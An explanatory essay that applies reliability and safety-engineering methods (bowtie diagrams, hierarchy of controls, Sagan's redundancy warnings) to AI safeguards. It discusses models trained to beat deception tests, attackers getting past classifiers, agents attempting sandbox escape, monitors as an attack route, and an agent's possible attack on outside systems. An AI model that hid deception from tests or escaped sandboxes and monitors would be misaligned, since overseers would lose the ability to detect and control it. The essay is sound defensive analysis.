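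A model's training can also undermine the tests. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver soon notices a flat tyre, but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. Developers can test a model by giving it an apparent opportunity to deceive them. If they then train it to pass such tests, it may become more honest, or better at deception and at beating the tests. The scores improve either way, so the training can turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

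Security engineers already deal with opponents who adapt. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on long experience with critical systems such as aircraft flight controls, and recommend borrowing the "design basis threat", a justified worst case that a system must withstand. For a classifier, this might be a skilled attacker with 1,000 accounts, three months and a full description of how the classifier works. A company could then report whether the classifier held against that attacker, which is easier to defend than an annual failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that threats beyond the design basis are much harder to prepare for, so the company would also need a plan for recovering if the classifier failed.

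The adaptive-adversary objection seriously weakens numerical estimates but affects classification less. Even after someone finds a way past an output filter, its function is still to block answers, and a diagram still shows what remains behind it. Analysts do need a stricter test of independence, because an attacker who has learned how to reach each of two barriers can defeat both, even if they have no parts in common.

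The mitigation side of the diagram might be worthless against a sufficiently capable opponent. MIRI's engineer mostly doubts that anyone could mitigate a hostile superintelligence, and concludes that the best protection is not to build one until people know how to do so safely. This argument is very pessimistic, but it still relies on the ordinary distinction between prevention and mitigation.

### Training changes the hazard itself

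Engineers usually put barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm. Training an AI model changes the hazard itself. A model with no inclination to attack other computers is a different hazard from one that would attack them if it escaped its sandbox.

Such measures fit into safety engineers' hierarchy of controls, which ranks measures by how directly they deal with the source of danger. McDermid and colleagues at the University of York recommend using a hierarchy instead of relying on one control. With Kester Clegg, they developed the idea for general-purpose AI in the white paper *AI Guardrails*. The university's announcement, *New white paper* (2024), raises the question of whether the popular picture of "guardrails" is too simple. The table below uses the five levels common in workplace safety, with examples added for illustration.

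| Level | At a petrol depot | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination: remove the hazard | Stop storing fuel | Don't build the model |
| Substitution: replace it with a smaller one | Store a less flammable fuel | Use a less capable model, or train it to be less inclined to cause harm |
| Engineering controls: separate people from it | High-level trip, bund | Sandbox, output classifier |
| Administrative controls: change how people work | Operating procedures | Access rules, human approval |
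| Protective equipment: shield those exposed | Fire-resistant clothing | Better security at companies an agent might attack |

Measures near the top are normally stronger, because less has to go right at the moment of danger. This may not hold for training, because nobody can yet test a model's dispositions as confidently as a depot manager can test what is in a tank. Bloomfield and Rushby found that company and government frameworks mostly reduced risk by adjusting the model, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. They would add a separate guard that checks what the model does, particularly where checking a result is easier than producing it.

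Where a model's disposition belongs on a bowtie diagram depends on which event starts the line. In the Hugging Face incident, the line started with an agent that couldn't solve its task, so the model's own restraint counted as a barrier because it could still have stopped an attack. If the line had started with an agent trying to attack an outside system, that restraint would already have failed and would not count as a barrier.

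Misclassifying a control can lead an analyst to count its effect twice. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs lead to an attempted escape, and the sandbox fails to stop 2% of attempts. That makes 100 attempts and two escapes. Better training cuts the attempts to 0.1% of runs, or ten, so the expected number of escapes falls to 0.2. If an analyst starts from those ten attempts and also treats the training as a barrier that fails 10% of the time, they will predict only 0.02 escapes.

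McDermid and colleagues discuss a proposal for AI safety cases that makes a similar separation. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause one. The control argument concerns barriers, and the other two concern the hazard. A developer can also use deference, in which a trusted AI adviser vouches for the model. McDermid and colleagues think this option is the most prone to common-mode failure, where two systems fail in the same way, especially if the adviser learned from the same data as the model.

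This objection justifies adding a separate category to the classification for measures that reduce the hazard itself, much as the UK Civil Aviation Authority separates elimination from prevention. Treating every kind of training as an add-on barrier would make the diagram less accurate.

### Hazards too open-ended to draw

A petrol depot does a few well-understood things, whereas people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and the safeguards needed depend on the use. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it needs limits on how hard it can press against a frail person. In a factory, the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. A developer that sells one model for thousands of purposes can't draw a barrier diagram for each.

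*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) makes a similar comparison with aviation. Commercial flying now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of roughly 100. AI developers won't have 50 years, and because their systems are so general, they can't judge progress by a single measure such as deaths per kilometre.

Byrnes thinks engineering methods are indispensable but impossible to apply at present. He used to work alongside engineers who built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and under what conditions. Nobody could have written such a specification for Jeff Bezos in 1994, because the cloud computing business that Amazon later created didn't yet exist as an idea. An AI that founded and ran companies would be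 just as hard to specify.

But Byrnes also calls these methods the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time. The probe's builders could test its sensor against heat and radiation, but not inside the sun's atmosphere. Similarly, developers can safely test an advanced AI, but they can't safely test many such AIs operating freely across the world. Byrnes doesn't know how to apply the methods there, and doubts that AI companies have the skill, culture or time to do so.

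Byrnes argues that specifying only what an AI must not do would fail, because a clever AI would find loopholes in a literal list of prohibitions and nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably follows the spirit of the list. A reader of Byrnes's post suggested Leveson's methods instead, because they start from unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible.

Barriers outside the model avoid part of Byrnes's difficulty because they don't depend on the model obeying. A sandbox with no outside connection can stop data theft whatever the agent is planning. However, an AI that runs a company needs customers, suppliers and a bank account, so its owner can't keep it in that sandbox. Barrier analysis therefore suits a confined agent much better than the very autonomous AI that Byrnes has in mind.

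Bloomfield and Rushby offer more practical advice. They describe safety engineering as eight steps:

1. Describe the environment.
2. State what the system must do.
3. Analyse the hazards.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that those requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Assemble the whole argument that it is safe.

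Steps 6 and 7 are hard for AI in general because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works. Steps 1 to 5 are hard for general-purpose models because their developers don't know where people will use them.

They answer by working through representative uses in detail, both everyday ones and the worst imaginable. They also suggest guards that monitor a few external measurements, as a vet might check an animal's temperature, breathing and heart rate rather than every cell. For an AI agent, these could be the money it spends, the data it sends out and the number of copies running.

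Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the system against its requirements. The failures they describe come from faulty requirements, and ultimately from hazards that nobody had properly considered. Similarly, an AI company could sort every control on its diagram correctly and still leave out the line for the threat that mattered, as Anthropic did with its contractors. A plain list of safeguards has the same weakness, which is harder to notice because the list doesn't show which threats the company considered.

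Missing paths do more damage to overall risk figures, because a total has to include every path and one that nobody drew contributes zero. MIRI's engineer therefore starts from an opinion survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut this by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in alignment by another factor of 10. Even the best case leaves 5% ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 20,000. That is about 17 times the limit of 3 in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the danger that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The comparison shows how large the stakes are, but a company couldn't use it to decide which of its barriers to repair.

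McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, while in some tests tens of percent of jailbreak attempts succeed. Whether such a jailbreak rate is acceptable depends on what the model is doing, which the tests don't measure.

### When an extra layer makes things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire in three ways. An added guard might introduce a common-mode error that defeats the whole system. Guards might also shirk, each assuming another will act. Managers who feel better protected might overcompensate by taking greater risks.

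Institutional Investor retells two of Sagan's examples. Extra engines protect an aircraft against losing all its power, but each one could explode. Extra bodyguards protect against attackers, but any of them could be an attacker.

Suppose, using invented figures, that intruders have a 10% chance of attacking a nuclear site each year, each guard independently fails to stop them 20% of the time, and each guard has a 0.1% chance of stealing material each year.

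| Guards | Risk from intruders | Risk from guards | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| 4 | 0.016% | 0.4% | 0.42% |

The second and third guards make the site safer, and the fourth makes it slightly less safe. AI monitoring has a similar drawback, because each new tool needs access to the systems it monitors, and an intruder who takes over the tool may get that access too.

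The evidence for Sagan's warning is mixed. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs in real organisations. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, criticised an earlier article for overemphasising the pitfalls of redundancy, and distinguished failures that spread between parts from failures with a shared outside cause. Designers can limit the spread by isolating the parts, but a shared outside cause requires different protection.

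Complacency is harder to put in a formula. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it and the tendency to look for confirming evidence the main hazard in judging whether a system is safe. They want safety cases to record specific doubts, called defeaters, and keep them visible until someone answers each one or openly accepts the remaining risk. A company could do the same on a bowtie diagram by writing the best reason each barrier might not work beside it.

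Sagan's argument mostly supports classification, since a long, unsorted list of controls encourages people to feel safe and keep adding layers. But analysts usually sort controls only by what they would stop. They should also ask what each control might break or let in, as Bloomfield and Rushby do when a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay creates new hazards. Analysts who asked this about OpenAI's package server, which helped keep agents off the internet, would have found that it could also give agents a route to the internet.
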